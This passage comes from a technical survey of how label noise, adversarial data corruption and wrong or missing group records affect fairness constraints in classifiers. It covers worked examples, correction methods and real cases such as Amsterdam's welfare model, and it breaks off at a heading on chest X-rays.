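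The damage can be greater if the classifier must use the same rule for both groups. Wang and colleagues consider two groups that are identical except that group A's labels are correct and group B's contain errors in both directions at the same rate. Let $t$ and $f$ be the classifier's real true and false positive rates, which are the same in both groups, and let $a$ be the share of group B's recorded positives who are healthy. By the identities for observed rates, equal observed true positive rates require

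$$t = (1-a)\,t + a f, \quad\text{so}\quad a\,(t-f) = 0.$$

If $a$ is above zero, then $t = f$, so ill and healthy patients are equally likely to be flagged. If the only error doctors make is missing illness, $a$ is zero and the equation holds for every classifier. This is why Blum and Stangl's result is compatible with Wang and colleagues'.

The conclusion is weaker if the constraint allows the observed rates to differ by a tolerance $\varepsilon$, because $t - f$ can then be as large as $\varepsilon/a$. With half of each group ill and 30% of labels wrong in group B, $a$ is 0.3. A tolerance of 0.05 then limits $t - f$ to about 0.17, compared with 0.6 for the best classifier in the example.

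*Beyond Blackwell* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about noise in the information a decision maker sees, rather than in the training labels. If the noise affects only one group, the only rules that satisfy equalized odds are those that ignore the data. The best rule remains available if the same total amount of noise is spread evenly over both groups.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect on the Adult data by changing 30% of women's labels at random and leaving men's labels correct. They trained one classifier without a constraint and one with the reductions method, under equal true positive rates:

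| | Women, no constraint | Women, constraint | Men, no constraint | Men, constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 97.1% | 96.4% | 92.4% | 98.3% |
| False positive rate | 53.4% | 78.1% | 46.8% | 84.3% |
| Accuracy | 91.6% | 88.3% | 80.4% | 73.0% |

Men lost the most accuracy even though their labels were correct. Based on the figures, marking everyone positive would have been right for 69% of men and 89% of women. The constrained classifier was only slightly more accurate than that for men and slightly less accurate for women. The groups differ in more than their labels, so the theorem does not strictly apply. But the classifier trained on correct labels under equalized odds, a stricter criterion, had an overall accuracy of 83.8%, so the constraint alone does not explain the loss.

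### A faulty lemma

Wang and colleagues also try to calculate how unfair a classifier really is when it satisfies equalized odds on noisy labels. Their calculation relies on a lemma that states, for each group,

$$\text{TPR} = (1-\rho_1)\cdot\text{observed TPR} + \rho_1\cdot\text{observed FPR},$$

where $\rho_1$ is the noise rate among true positives. The proof assumes that once we know a person's recorded label, the true label says nothing more about the classifier's decision. Their noise model implies something else: once we know the true label, the recorded label says nothing more.

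Suppose a classifier is perfect, half of the people are truly positive, and 30% of each class is mislabeled. The true and false positive rates measured against those labels are 0.7 and 0.3. From these, the lemma incorrectly gives a true positive rate of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, when the real rate is 1.

The theorem derived from the lemma can also be wrong about which error rate differs between groups. Suppose 40% of group B is ill, doctors miss 30% of those patients and make no other errors, and a classifier has an observed true positive rate of 0.8 and an observed false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups. The theorem predicts a true gap of 0.18 in true positive rates and none in false positive rates. By the standard identities, the true positive rates are equal, and the false positive rate is 0.08 in group B and 0.20 in group A.

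Wang and colleagues also conclude from the lemma that equalized odds on noisy labels is safe when both groups have the same noise rates. This is false when base rates differ, as in the earlier example with 10% errors. Their proof about identical groups uses the same faulty step, but its conclusion follows from the identities, as shown above, when the classifier applies one rule to both groups.

They are still right to warn more broadly that equalized odds in the records does not imply equalized odds in reality, and their experiments support this. They added different errors to each group's labels in five datasets and trained classifiers under equalized odds. In every test, the violation measured on correct labels was larger than when the classifier was trained on correct labels. On COMPAS arrest data with four groups defined by race and sex, the violation rose from 5.9% to 12.9%, and accuracy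 fell from 66.0% to 53.7%. On law school data, accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. Both sides of each comparison used the constraint, so the results don't show whether dropping it would have helped.

### Errors chosen by an adversary

A hospital that doesn't know what kind of errors its files contain may want to plan for the worst case. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, assume that an adversary controls each file with a small probability $\alpha$. The adversary knows the population and the learning algorithm, and can replace everything in the files it controls, including the features and the group.

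Corrupted files reduce accuracy even without a fairness constraint. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) restates the classical result that a learner can guarantee an error rate of $\varepsilon$ only if the share of corrupted files is below $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. With 1% of files corrupted, the hospital cannot guarantee an error rate below about 1%.

The damage to fairness can be much larger. Let $s$ again be the smaller group's share of the patients, and let $q$ be the share of all patients who are both ill and in the group where such patients are rarer. Konstantinov and Lampert prove that for some families of classifiers, whatever the learning algorithm, an adversary can with probability at least one half raise the fairness gap above that of the best classifier by at least

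$$\frac{\alpha}{2s(1-s)(1-\alpha)} \ \text{(demographic parity)}, \qquad \frac{\alpha}{2q(1-\alpha)} \ \text{(equal opportunity)}.$$

Both expressions stop growing when the gap reaches its maximum. With 1% of files corrupted and 40% of each group ill, they give:

| Smaller group's share of patients | Added demographic parity gap | Added equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.06 | 0.13 |
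| 2% | 0.26 | 0.63 |

The proof uses two populations that differ only in two rare kinds of file. The adversary adds files of those kinds at the same rate as the real ones, but with the groups and labels swapped. Both populations then produce the same training data, but each has a different best classifier. Any algorithm must therefore choose a poor classifier for at least one of them, however many files it has.

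For some families, the adversary can also do this without reducing accuracy. The hospital then gets a classifier as accurate as any available, but with a demographic parity gap at least $\alpha/(2s)$ larger than necessary, which an audit of accuracy would not detect. Konstantinov and Lampert also give algorithms that limit the added gap to the order of $\alpha/s$ for demographic parity and $\alpha/q$ for equal opportunity, and no method can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor.

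Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, reach a more optimistic result by letting the classifier ignore its usual rule for a random share of patients and toss a weighted coin instead. They ask how much accuracy the hospital loses if its classifier must satisfy the criterion exactly on the corrupted data:

| Criterion | Loss of accuracy | With 1% of files corrupted, ignoring constants |
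|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Order of $\alpha$ | 1 percentage point |
| Calibration within each group | Order of $\alpha$ | 1 percentage point |
| Equal opportunity | Order of $\sqrt{\alpha}$ | 10 percentage points |
| Equalized odds | Constant | Does not shrink as $\alpha$ falls |
| Predictive parity | Constant | Does not shrink as $\alpha$ falls |

Under demographic parity, the share of all patients affected by compensating for corrupted files does not depend on the size of the smaller group. If group B makes up 10% of patients, an adversary who controls 1% of the files can change the group's apparent acceptance rate by about 9 percentage points. Random decisions for a similar share of the group, or about 1% of all patients, can compensate for this.

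Equal opportunity is harder because the adversary needs to change only files with a positive label. In the worst case that Blum and colleagues construct, group B's share is $\sqrt{\alpha}$, or 10% when $\alpha$ is 1%. The hospital must then either accept poor decisions for group B or lose about 10 percentage points of accuracy in group A.

Suppose group B is no larger than the adversary's share of the files. The adversary can copy each of the group's files and reverse the label. Half of any patients the classifier flags in group B then appear healthy, and predictive parity forces it to do equally badly in group A. Calibration avoids this because the classifier can give everyone in group B a score of 0.5 and keep its accurate scores for group A.

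These rates measure only accuracy. The classifier satisfies the fairness criterion on the corrupted data, but its real fairness gap can still be large. The adversary is also much stronger than a careless doctor because it can move people between groups and invent patients. Wrong diagnoses alone cannot hide a violation of demographic parity.

### What decides the outcome

Whether a constraint can help depends first on whether the best classifier still satisfies it on the hospital's files. The table is based on Blum and Stangl's assumptions that the groups have equal base rates and that the best classifier has the same true and false positive rates in both groups.

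| Problem in the files | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random missed diagnoses in group B | Satisfied | Violated | Satisfied |
| Random false diagnoses in group B | Violated | Violated | Satisfied |
| Missed diagnoses in group B, only among patients with few risk factors | Violated | Violated | Satisfied |
| Random missing files of ill patients in group B | Satisfied | Satisfied | Violated |
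| The same random label errors in both groups | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |

In the cases marked "violated" in the table, the constraint excludes the best classifier, so training has to produce another one. Demographic parity looks safest here only because the base rates are equal. When base rates differ, it usually excludes the best classifier, even if every label is correct.

Where the table says "satisfied", the constraint leads training to the best classifier only if that classifier also has fewer recorded errors than the others that meet the constraint. This requires a group with good labels that is large enough to outweigh the bad labels. If doctors missed half of the ill patients in both groups of the example, flagging nobody would produce the fewest recorded errors and satisfy all three criteria, so no constraint in the table would lead training to the best classifier.

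## Can wrong labels or wrong group records be corrected?

Where no fairness constraint can help, a hospital that knows how often its doctors are wrong can instead adjust the loss it trains on and the rates it audits so that the errors cancel on average.

### If the hospital knows the noise rates

Wang and colleagues train with a corrected loss that they take from earlier research on noisy labels. For a given decision, let $\ell(1)$ be the loss if the patient is ill and $\ell(0)$ the loss if the patient is healthy. As before, $\rho_1$ is the noise rate among the ill patients of a group and $\rho_0$ the rate among its healthy ones. The program uses $\tilde\ell(1)$ for a patient with a positive record and $\tilde\ell(0)$ for one with a negative record:

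$$\tilde\ell(1)=\frac{(1-\rho_0)\,\ell(1)-\rho_1\,\ell(0)}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1},\qquad \tilde\ell(0)=\frac{(1-\rho_1)\,\ell(0)-\rho_0\,\ell(1)}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}.$$

An ill patient has a positive record with probability $1-\rho_1$ and a negative one with probability $\rho_1$. In the average over the two, the terms with $\ell(0)$ cancel:

$$(1-\rho_1)\,\tilde\ell(1)+\rho_1\,\tilde\ell(0)=\frac{(1-\rho_1)(1-\rho_0)-\rho_1\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}\,\ell(1)=\ell(1).$$

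The expected loss is therefore the one the true label would give, and the same holds for healthy patients.

Take group B from the earlier training example, where doctors miss half of the ill patients and make no other errors. If each wrong decision costs 1, the corrected losses are:

| Record | Loss if flagged | Loss if not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | −1 | 2 |
| No diagnosis | 1 | 0 |

Of the 500 patients with many risk factors, 200 have a diagnosis. The corrected error count is 300 − 200 = 100 if the program flags all 500, and 400 if it flags none of them. These are the true numbers of errors, because 400 of the 500 are ill. The program now flags these patients without any fairness constraint, whereas it would flag nobody if it used the uncorrected records.

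An auditor can correct measured rates in a similar way. With $a$ for the share of recorded positives who are healthy and $b$ for the share of recorded negatives who are ill, solving the identities for observed rates gives

$$\text{TPR}=\frac{(1-b)\cdot\text{observed TPR}-a\cdot\text{observed FPR}}{1-a-b}.$$

In the earlier example with 10% errors, group B had an observed true positive rate of 0.615 and an observed false positive rate of 0.216, with $a$ = 0.308 and $b$ = 0.027. The formula gives 0.80, which is the group's real true positive rate, so the false gap between the groups disappears.

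The correction makes the estimate less precise. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.3, the denominator is 0.4, so the auditor multiplies the observed difference between the two rates by 2.5. The sampling error of that difference grows by the same factor, and the auditor needs 6.25 times as many files to restore the original precision. In the worked bound, 1,000 recorded positives per group and an observed gap of 0.02 gave a certified gap of 0.114. If 0.02 is instead the corrected gap, and each group also has 1,000 recorded negatives, the certified gap is about 0.27. It is larger because the allowance for error is now split among four observed rates, and the margin of each group's corrected rate is 2.5 times as wide as the margins of its observed rates.

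Both corrections assume that errors occur at random within a group. This assumption fails in the earlier case where, in group B, doctors miss only ill patients with few risk factors. Since $a$ is zero there, the formula leaves the true positive rate at its observed value of 1, although the real rate is 0.8.

### Why the files do not reveal the noise rates

In group B, 40% of the patients with many risk factors and 10% of the others have a diagnosis. Several explanations fit these figures equally well:

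| Ill patients whom doctors miss | Ill, with many risk factors | Ill, with few risk factors | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 10% | Flags nobody |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | Flags those with many risk factors |
| 60% | 100% | 25% | Flags those with many risk factors |

All three produce the same files, no matter how many the hospital collects. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a program learns the noise rates together with the classifier, more than one classifier therefore minimises the loss, and some of them may be biased.

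Estimating the noise rate requires information from outside the data. If the hospital knows that every patient with a certain biopsy result is ill, the share of these patients without a diagnosis gives the noise rate. The base rate can also be used: if half of group B is ill and only a quarter has a diagnosis, doctors miss half of the group's ill patients. Blum and Stangl's reweighting of diagnosed patients also relies on an assumption about base rates, that they are the same in both groups.

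Wang and colleagues estimate the rates by a method called confident learning, which assumes in effect that a person's features nearly settle the true label. It has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the recorded labels.
2. In each group, compute the average predicted chance of illness among patients with a diagnosis. Anyone whose predicted chance reaches that average counts as ill, whatever the record shows. A similar threshold identifies the healthy.
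3. Compare these presumed labels with the recorded ones, and scale the counts to match the totals in the files.

For group B, the classifier predicts 0.4 for patients with many risk factors and 0.1 for the others, and the threshold for illness is 0.34. Confident learning therefore treats all 500 patients with many risk factors as ill and the other 500 as healthy. It estimates that doctors miss 60% of ill patients and wrongly diagnose 10% of healthy ones, but the real figures are 50% and 0%. With these estimates, the corrected loss still selects the right classifier, but it gives an estimate of zero errors for that classifier, which actually makes 200.

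### What a small audited sample adds

A hospital could have specialists re-examine some patients and use their findings as trusted labels. Adriaensen and colleagues calculate the sample size from Hoeffding's inequality, as in the worked bound. To estimate one noise rate with 95% confidence, the hospital needs about 184 truly ill patients from group B for a margin of 10 percentage points, or about 740 for a margin of 5. The specialists will have to examine more people than this to find enough who are ill. Finding 184 ill patients takes about 370 examinations if half of the group is ill, but about 9,200 if the base rate is 2%.

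A rough estimate of the miss rate is often enough for training. In the example, training with the corrected loss produces the right classifier for any assumed miss rate between 20% and 80%. Adriaensen and colleagues ran simulations where the real rate was 30%. Their method was most accurate when they supplied the correct rate, but small errors did little harm.

Errors in $a$ or $b$ matter more in an audit because they carry over into the corrected gap. But the hospital can also use the same 184 ill patients to measure group B's true positive rate directly, with the same 10-point margin and no inversion.

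### A loss that needs one number per group

Wang and colleagues also adapt peer loss, which requires less knowledge of the errors. It takes the usual loss for a patient and subtracts the loss from comparing the decision for one random patient with the recorded label of another, both from the same group. A classifier therefore can't lower its loss by giving everyone the same decision.

In group B, flagging the patients with many risk factors disagrees with 35% of the recorded labels. Random pairs of predictions and labels disagree 50% of the time, so the peer loss is −0.15. Flagging nobody has a peer loss of zero. Minimizing peer loss therefore favors the right classifier, without requiring the number of missing diagnoses. With true labels, the peer loss would be −0.30. Label errors shrink it by the factor $1-\rho_0-\rho_1$, which is 0.5 here. Wang and colleagues divide by that factor in each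 group so that a group with poor labels counts as much as one with good labels. If the base rate is not one half, the subtracted term also needs a weight, which they choose by trying values on held-out data.

Their experiment on five datasets with added label errors, all under equalized odds, also tested both losses. The table shows the largest gap in true or false positive rates, measured on correct test labels, when the program had to estimate the noise rates itself:

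| Dataset | Gap, no correction | Gap, corrected loss | Gap, peer loss | Accuracy, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 8.4% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 76.1%, 76.0%, 75.1% |
| COMPAS arrests, two groups | 3.0% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 60.7%, 62.3%, 65.3% |
| COMPAS arrests, four groups | 12.9% | 2.5% | 1.4% | 53.7%, 58.8%, 57.6% |
| COMPAS violent crime | 7.2% | 7.8% | 0.7% | 52.2%, 55.4%, 52.7% |
| German credit | 2.7% | 11.1% | 1.6% | 70.5%, 71.5%, 70.5% |
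| Law school | 2.7% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 90.2%, 89.9%, 90.3% |

Peer loss reduced the gap every time, but the corrected loss quadrupled it on the German data, which has only 1,000 records. The researchers had changed 55% of men's positive labels and 35% of their negative ones in that data, so $1-\rho_0-\rho_1$ was 0.1 and the correction multiplied any sampling error for men by about ten.

A small gap can also come from a useless classifier. With the true noise rates, peer loss had a gap of 0.00% and an accuracy of 70.0% on the German data. Approving everyone would give the same gap and accuracy, since 70% of the applicants in that dataset are good credit risks.

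The fairness constraints in these tests are based on Wang and colleagues' faulty lemma, so the results do not show how well training would work with the correct inversion. On the Adult data without added errors, where no correction was needed, the corrected loss raised the gap from 0.5% to 3.5% and lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 77.0%.

### Finding and changing individual labels

A hospital could try to find and correct the wrong labels instead of adjusting the loss. Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, compared six methods that do this automatically. They took nine public datasets, chose a feature in each to define the groups, and added label errors that favoured one group. They then trained classifiers on the original, corrupted and corrected labels.

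The method that restored the most labels barely improved fairness. It trains a set of classifiers on the corrupted data and changes the labels that most clearly conflict with their predictions. One likely reason is that classifiers trained on biased labels reproduce the bias, so their predictions match many of the biased labels. Another method sorts people into clusters and favours the most common label in each. It removed the most unfairness, but its predictions were much less accurate. The best compromise was a hybrid method that changes a doubtful label only if two very different models predict the same new label.

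Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also applied the methods to the test labels, as a hospital might if it had no correct labels. Three of the six methods then made the classifiers trained with them look more accurate than they were. The groups in these datasets were arbitrary, so the ranking of methods may not hold for data with real discrimination.

Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, look for training cases that push a model towards mistakes. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test case $k$ would change if training case $j$ counted slightly more:

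$$\text{influence of } j \text{ on } k \approx -\nabla L_k^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L_j.$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the direction of parameter change that raises a case's loss fastest, and $H$ describes the curvature of the average training loss. A training case is suspect if its average influence on the misclassified test cases is high.

The first test used images of handwritten fours and nines from the MNIST dataset, with 20% of the nines relabelled as fours. At one cutoff, the method flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.40% of the correct ones. A reviewer would have had to recheck about 1,100 images, nearly all of them mislabelled.

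They then changed 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Wrong labels still tended to score higher, but their scores overlapped far more with those of correct labels. For one misclassified X-ray, three of the ten most harmful training images had wrong labels. The network was too large for an exact calculation, so the researchers used only its last layer, which may partly explain the weaker results. The method also relies on the test labels to identify the model's mistakes, so a hospital whose test files contain the same missed diagnoses would start from the wrong list of mistakes.

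### Writing down how the errors arise

Adriaensen and colleagues let the user describe the errors in a short program that combines logical rules with probabilities. For group B, one rule would be that an ill patient lacks a diagnosis with probability 0.5. A neural network predicts the true label, the program converts that into a prediction of the recorded label, and training compares this prediction with the records. If the network gives patients with many risk factors a 0.8 chance of illness, the program predicts that 40% have a diagnosis, which matches the data. After training, the hospital uses the network without the program.

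The method works without a fairness constraint, so it can preserve a real difference between groups. In simulations where the true labels depended on group membership, it nearly reproduced the real difference in acceptance rates, while methods that enforce demographic parity pushed the difference towards zero.

One test used records of 856 students whose exam results were known. In an earlier study, researchers had primed annotators to be biased against male students, then asked them to guess from each student's file whether the student would pass. Adriaensen and colleagues trained classifiers on the guesses and tested them on the exam results. Their method had a higher F1 score than the other bias-reducing methods, but the others appeared better when tested on the guesses. A simpler program that did not allow for errors in students' favour did better than the full one. Only 149 students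 had failed, which allowed only a rough estimate of the rate of such errors.

A second test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to predict whether a person's mouth was slightly open. The labelling errors were related to three other attributes, such as smiling. Correcting for all three worked much better than correcting for any one alone. In both tests, the researchers estimated the noise rates from data that had both kinds of label. Most hospitals don't have such data.

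### Several annotators for each case

When several people label the same case, their disagreements give some information about their errors. Their labels are usually combined by majority vote. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, prove that the vote approaches the true labels if enough of the annotators are reliable. If each annotator is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, then by their theorem the demographic parity gap in the combined labels differs from the gap in the true labels by at most $2\times 0.8^R$ for $R$ annotators. This limit is 0.21 with 10 annotators and 0.02 with 20.

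Majority voting among a few annotators can amplify a bias they share. Suppose each annotator independently gives a positive label to 60% of group A and 40% of group B, a gap of 0.20. A majority vote of three annotators gives positive labels to about 65% and 35%, which widens the gap to 0.30, and with five annotators the gap is 0.37. In Singer and colleagues' simulations with mostly competent annotators, majority voting increased the gap when there were fewer than about 15 annotators.

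The FairCrowd algorithm adjusts the combined labels until they meet a chosen limit on the demographic parity gap. It estimates the chance that each case is positive, then moves the threshold for a positive label in opposite directions for the two groups, for example to 0.6 and 0.4 if the groups are the same size. The tests used 1,000 COMPAS defendants, each judged by 20 people, and two sets of online comments. FairCrowd generally had higher F1 scores than an older method that changes labels without using these estimates, especially under strict limits.

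Singer and colleagues chose demographic parity because it needs no true labels. But when base rates differ between groups, labels that give each group the same share of positive labels must contain errors, so FairCrowd does not restore the true labels.

### Using the group with better labels

Sometimes one group's labels are reliable enough to serve as a standard for the rest. Parikh and colleagues apply this idea to outlines drawn on images. Their network learns a separate drawing style for each group, then uses the more reliable group's style for everyone at prediction time. In one version, it also ignores the edges of the other group's outlines during training.

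In a test with 30,000 photographs of faces, they shrank the outlines on women's faces and left the men's alone. They measured accuracy by the overlap between the predicted and true outlines as a share of the area that either covers:

| Women's outlines shrunk | Gap in overlap, ordinary training | With fairness constraints | With the men's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 5.5 points | 5.6 to 5.8 points | 0.5 points |
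| All | 21.0 points | Not closed | 8.9 points |

On skin lesions, the gap between lighter and darker skin fell from 19.6 to 6.7 points. On cell images, where the two drawing styles differed only slightly, the method did no better than a fairness constraint.

Someone has to know which group has the better labels. Parikh and colleagues also had the program choose the group with the lower loss early in training, but this reduced the gap in the face test only to 4.2 and 16.1 points. A low loss may mean that the images are easy rather than well labelled. If every group's outlines are wrong, the network reproduces the errors. Parikh and colleagues' audit also gave a weaker signal when all the women's outlines were wrong than when half were.

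### When people are in the wrong group

Group records can be wrong too. A patient may conceal their ethnicity, or a clerk may guess it. Let $c_A$ be the share of people recorded in group A who belong to group B, and $c_B$ the share recorded in group B who belong to group A. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, prove that if these mistakes are random within each group, then for demographic parity

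$$\text{measured gap} = (1-c_A-c_B)\times\text{true gap}.$$

Suppose a hospital flags 50% of group A and 40% of group B, with $c_A$ = 0.1 and $c_B$ = 0.2. The measured rates are 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.49 and 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.42, so the measured gap is 0.07, while the true gap is 0.10. To keep the true gap below 0.05, the hospital must keep the measured gap below 0.035. It can use this tighter limit with any training method that accepts a limit on the gap. The same formula applies to equal opportunity, with the two shares computed among ill patients only.

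Random errors in group records can hide a gap between groups but cannot create one, whereas label errors can do both. Group errors shrink the measured gap more when one group is small. Suppose 15% of the patients in each group have the wrong record. If the groups are equally large, the measured gap is 0.70 times the true gap. If group B makes up only 10% of patients, 61% of those recorded in it belong to group A, and the measured gap is only 0.37 times the true gap. Keeping the true gap within 0.05 then requires a measured gap of at most 0.018, and dividing the measured gap by 0.37 to correct it makes its sampling error almost three times as large.

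Lamy and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS by reversing 15% of the race records at random. The tighter limit brought the classifier's gap on the true records close to the intended level and lowered accuracy slightly. Without the tighter limit, the gap was well above that level. Trying to repair each person's record first lowered accuracy much more. An institution could also add such errors on purpose to protect privacy. After 15% random reversals, seeing someone's record changes the odds that they belong to a group by a factor of at most 5.7.

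In *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, Celis, Huang and colleagues (2021) extend the correction to more than two groups and to criteria such as predictive parity. They assume the institution knows a table $H$, in which $H_{ij}$ is the probability that a member of group $i$ is recorded as belonging to group $j$, and that every group's records are right more often than not. They use the table's inverse to estimate true counts from recorded ones.

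For example, suppose the files list 10% of group A's members under group B and 20% of group B's members under group A. If they show 302 flagged patients in group A and 158 in group B, the estimate for group A is (0.8 × 302 − 0.2 × 158)/0.7 = 300, and the estimate for group B is 160. The same calculation gives the size of each group, and dividing a group's flagged patients by its size gives its acceptance rate. For predictive parity, the program separately estimates the number of flagged patients and the number of those who are ill. Lamy and colleagues' single factor would not be enough there, because the set of flagged patients changes with the classifier.

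Celis and colleagues define fairness by a ratio, such as requiring the lowest group's acceptance rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. They prove that, with high probability, their classifier nearly meets the chosen ratio for the true groups and is nearly as accurate as the most accurate classifier that fully meets it. The theorem requires that the event whose rates are compared, such as acceptance, is not too rare in any group under that most accurate classifier. On the Adult and COMPAS data, the method usually offered a better balance of accuracy and fairness than earlier ones. The guarantee depends on $H$, which the institution usually has to estimate from a sample with known groups.

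### When group records are missing

People may decline to state their group, and privacy rules may stop an institution from asking. A missing record does less harm in training than a wrong one. *FairSplit* (2026), which introduces a method for training fairer image classifiers, tests it on CelebA. Without the method the demographic parity gap was 52.8 points:

| Share of group records affected | Gap if missing | Gap if possibly wrong |
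|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.8 | 28.3 |
| 30% | 28.0 | 53.1 |
| 50% | 36.7 | 54.0 |

The benefit disappeared when 30% of the records were wrong, but the experiment made no adjustment for the errors. Under Lamy and colleagues' formula, the gap measured from such records would still be 40% of the true gap if the groups were equally large, so the records contain usable information.

A hospital can also use incomplete patient records. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) applies fairness constraints to every combination of groups that a person's known attributes allow. If a patient's sex is known but not their marital status, the patient still counts in comparisons by sex. On the Adult dataset, the method gave a better balance of fairness and accuracy than one that requires complete records, although the test removed only 1% of the entries for one attribute.

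The other remedy is to guess the missing groups from features such as surname and address. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes such proxies as a way to estimate fairness when records are incomplete. Celis and colleagues suggest that census data on surnames and places could also supply the table $H$. But errors in such guesses are unlikely to be random. Suppose a lender accepts 50% of group A and 40% of group B, and the groups are equally large. Half of group B lives in mixed neighbourhoods and is accepted at a rate of 50%, and the other half at 30%. If the proxy places everyone from the mixed neighbourhoods in group A, the measured rates are 50% and 30%, a gap of 0.20 when the real one is 0.10. A third of the people recorded in group A belong to group B, so Lamy and colleagues' correction would divide the measured gap by two thirds and raise the estimate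 to 0.30.

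## What has happened to fairness guarantees in real use?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers created the problem by reversing labels or resampling people. Such tests favour methods whose assumptions match the problem the researchers created. There is less evidence on natural population changes and real annotator mistakes. None of the cases below involved a formal high-confidence guarantee. In each, a classifier looked fair on the available data, sometimes only after adjustment, and people then applied it elsewhere.

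### A welfare model in Amsterdam

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model was trained on 3,400 past investigations and used 15 characteristics of each applicant, excluding gender, nationality and age. Investigators could request an applicant's bank records or visit their home. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of investigations.

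Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the city's fairness criterion, the false positive share. This is the number of people in a group who are wrongly flagged divided by the size of the whole group, which equals (1 − base rate) × false positive rate. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It can calculate this share by investigating only the people it flags, whereas to calculate a true or false positive rate it would also need the truth about everyone else.

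The original model had these rates:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the measures in the first three rows, and Dutch applicants fare worse on the last. The figures imply that the two groups have base rates of about 60% and 47%, and the criteria usually conflict when base rates differ. On the city's own criterion, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

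The city responded by reweighting the training data. It gave more weight to Western applicants who merited investigation and to non-Western applicants who did not, and less weight to the rest, which made the two groups' base rates look more alike. The false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants then became almost equal. The city did not try to correct any other gap, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened. The city stated in *Researchworthiness*, its public Algorithm Register entry on the model, that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

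In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the adjusted model. The gap reappeared in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation. The city stopped the pilot that November and went back to its caseworkers, who, according to the city's own analysis, also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

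Lighthouse Reports finds it difficult to say what caused the decline in performance. More than half of the training cases merited investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population, so the threshold was probably too low for ordinary applications. A low threshold would explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why the bias reversed. If the adjusted model wrongly flagged 16% of each group at base rates of 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones, its false positive rates would be 0.40 and 0.30. If both base rates then fell to 10% and these rates stayed the same, the model would wrongly flag 36% of non-Dutch and 27% of Dutch applicants. In real use, it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often.

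The labels may also have contributed to the gap, since the city acknowledged that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. Chance may have contributed too. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be a gap of 3.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.9. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur about 8% of the time even if the model treated men and women alike.

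### From general to cardiac intensive care

Schrouff and colleagues, whose skin-condition model became less fair when they applied it to cases from Colombia, also tested what happens to a fairness adjustment. Their second model predicts whether a patient will stay in intensive care for more than three days. Hospitals record the length of a stay far more reliably than a diagnosis, so label error is unlikely to explain the result.

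Researchers trained a model on 17,641 patients from a Boston hospital's general units (medical, surgical and trauma) and applied it to 10,442 patients in its two cardiac units. They adjusted the finished model's predictions to enforce equalized odds across age groups. In the general units, this reduced the equalized odds gap almost to zero and the largest difference in accuracy between age groups from 7 percentage points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, the same adjustment raised the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16, and the difference in accuracy grew to 11.4 points. Adjusting for demographic parity instead also worked in the general units, but in the cardiac units it left a gap of 0.078, slightly more than without the adjustment.

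The unadjusted model performed relatively badly for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units but relatively well for them in the cardiac units. A correction fitted in the general units to favour these patients would therefore have increased the advantage they already had in the cardiac units.

Schrouff and colleagues attribute the failure to several shifts at once. The cardiac patients were older, 65% of them were men compared with 50% in the general units, and they differed in their existing illnesses and treatments. These differences all depend on why a patient needs intensive care, which was not an input to the model. The causal method of Singh and colleagues would not have helped, because no set of the available features met its conditions.

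### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

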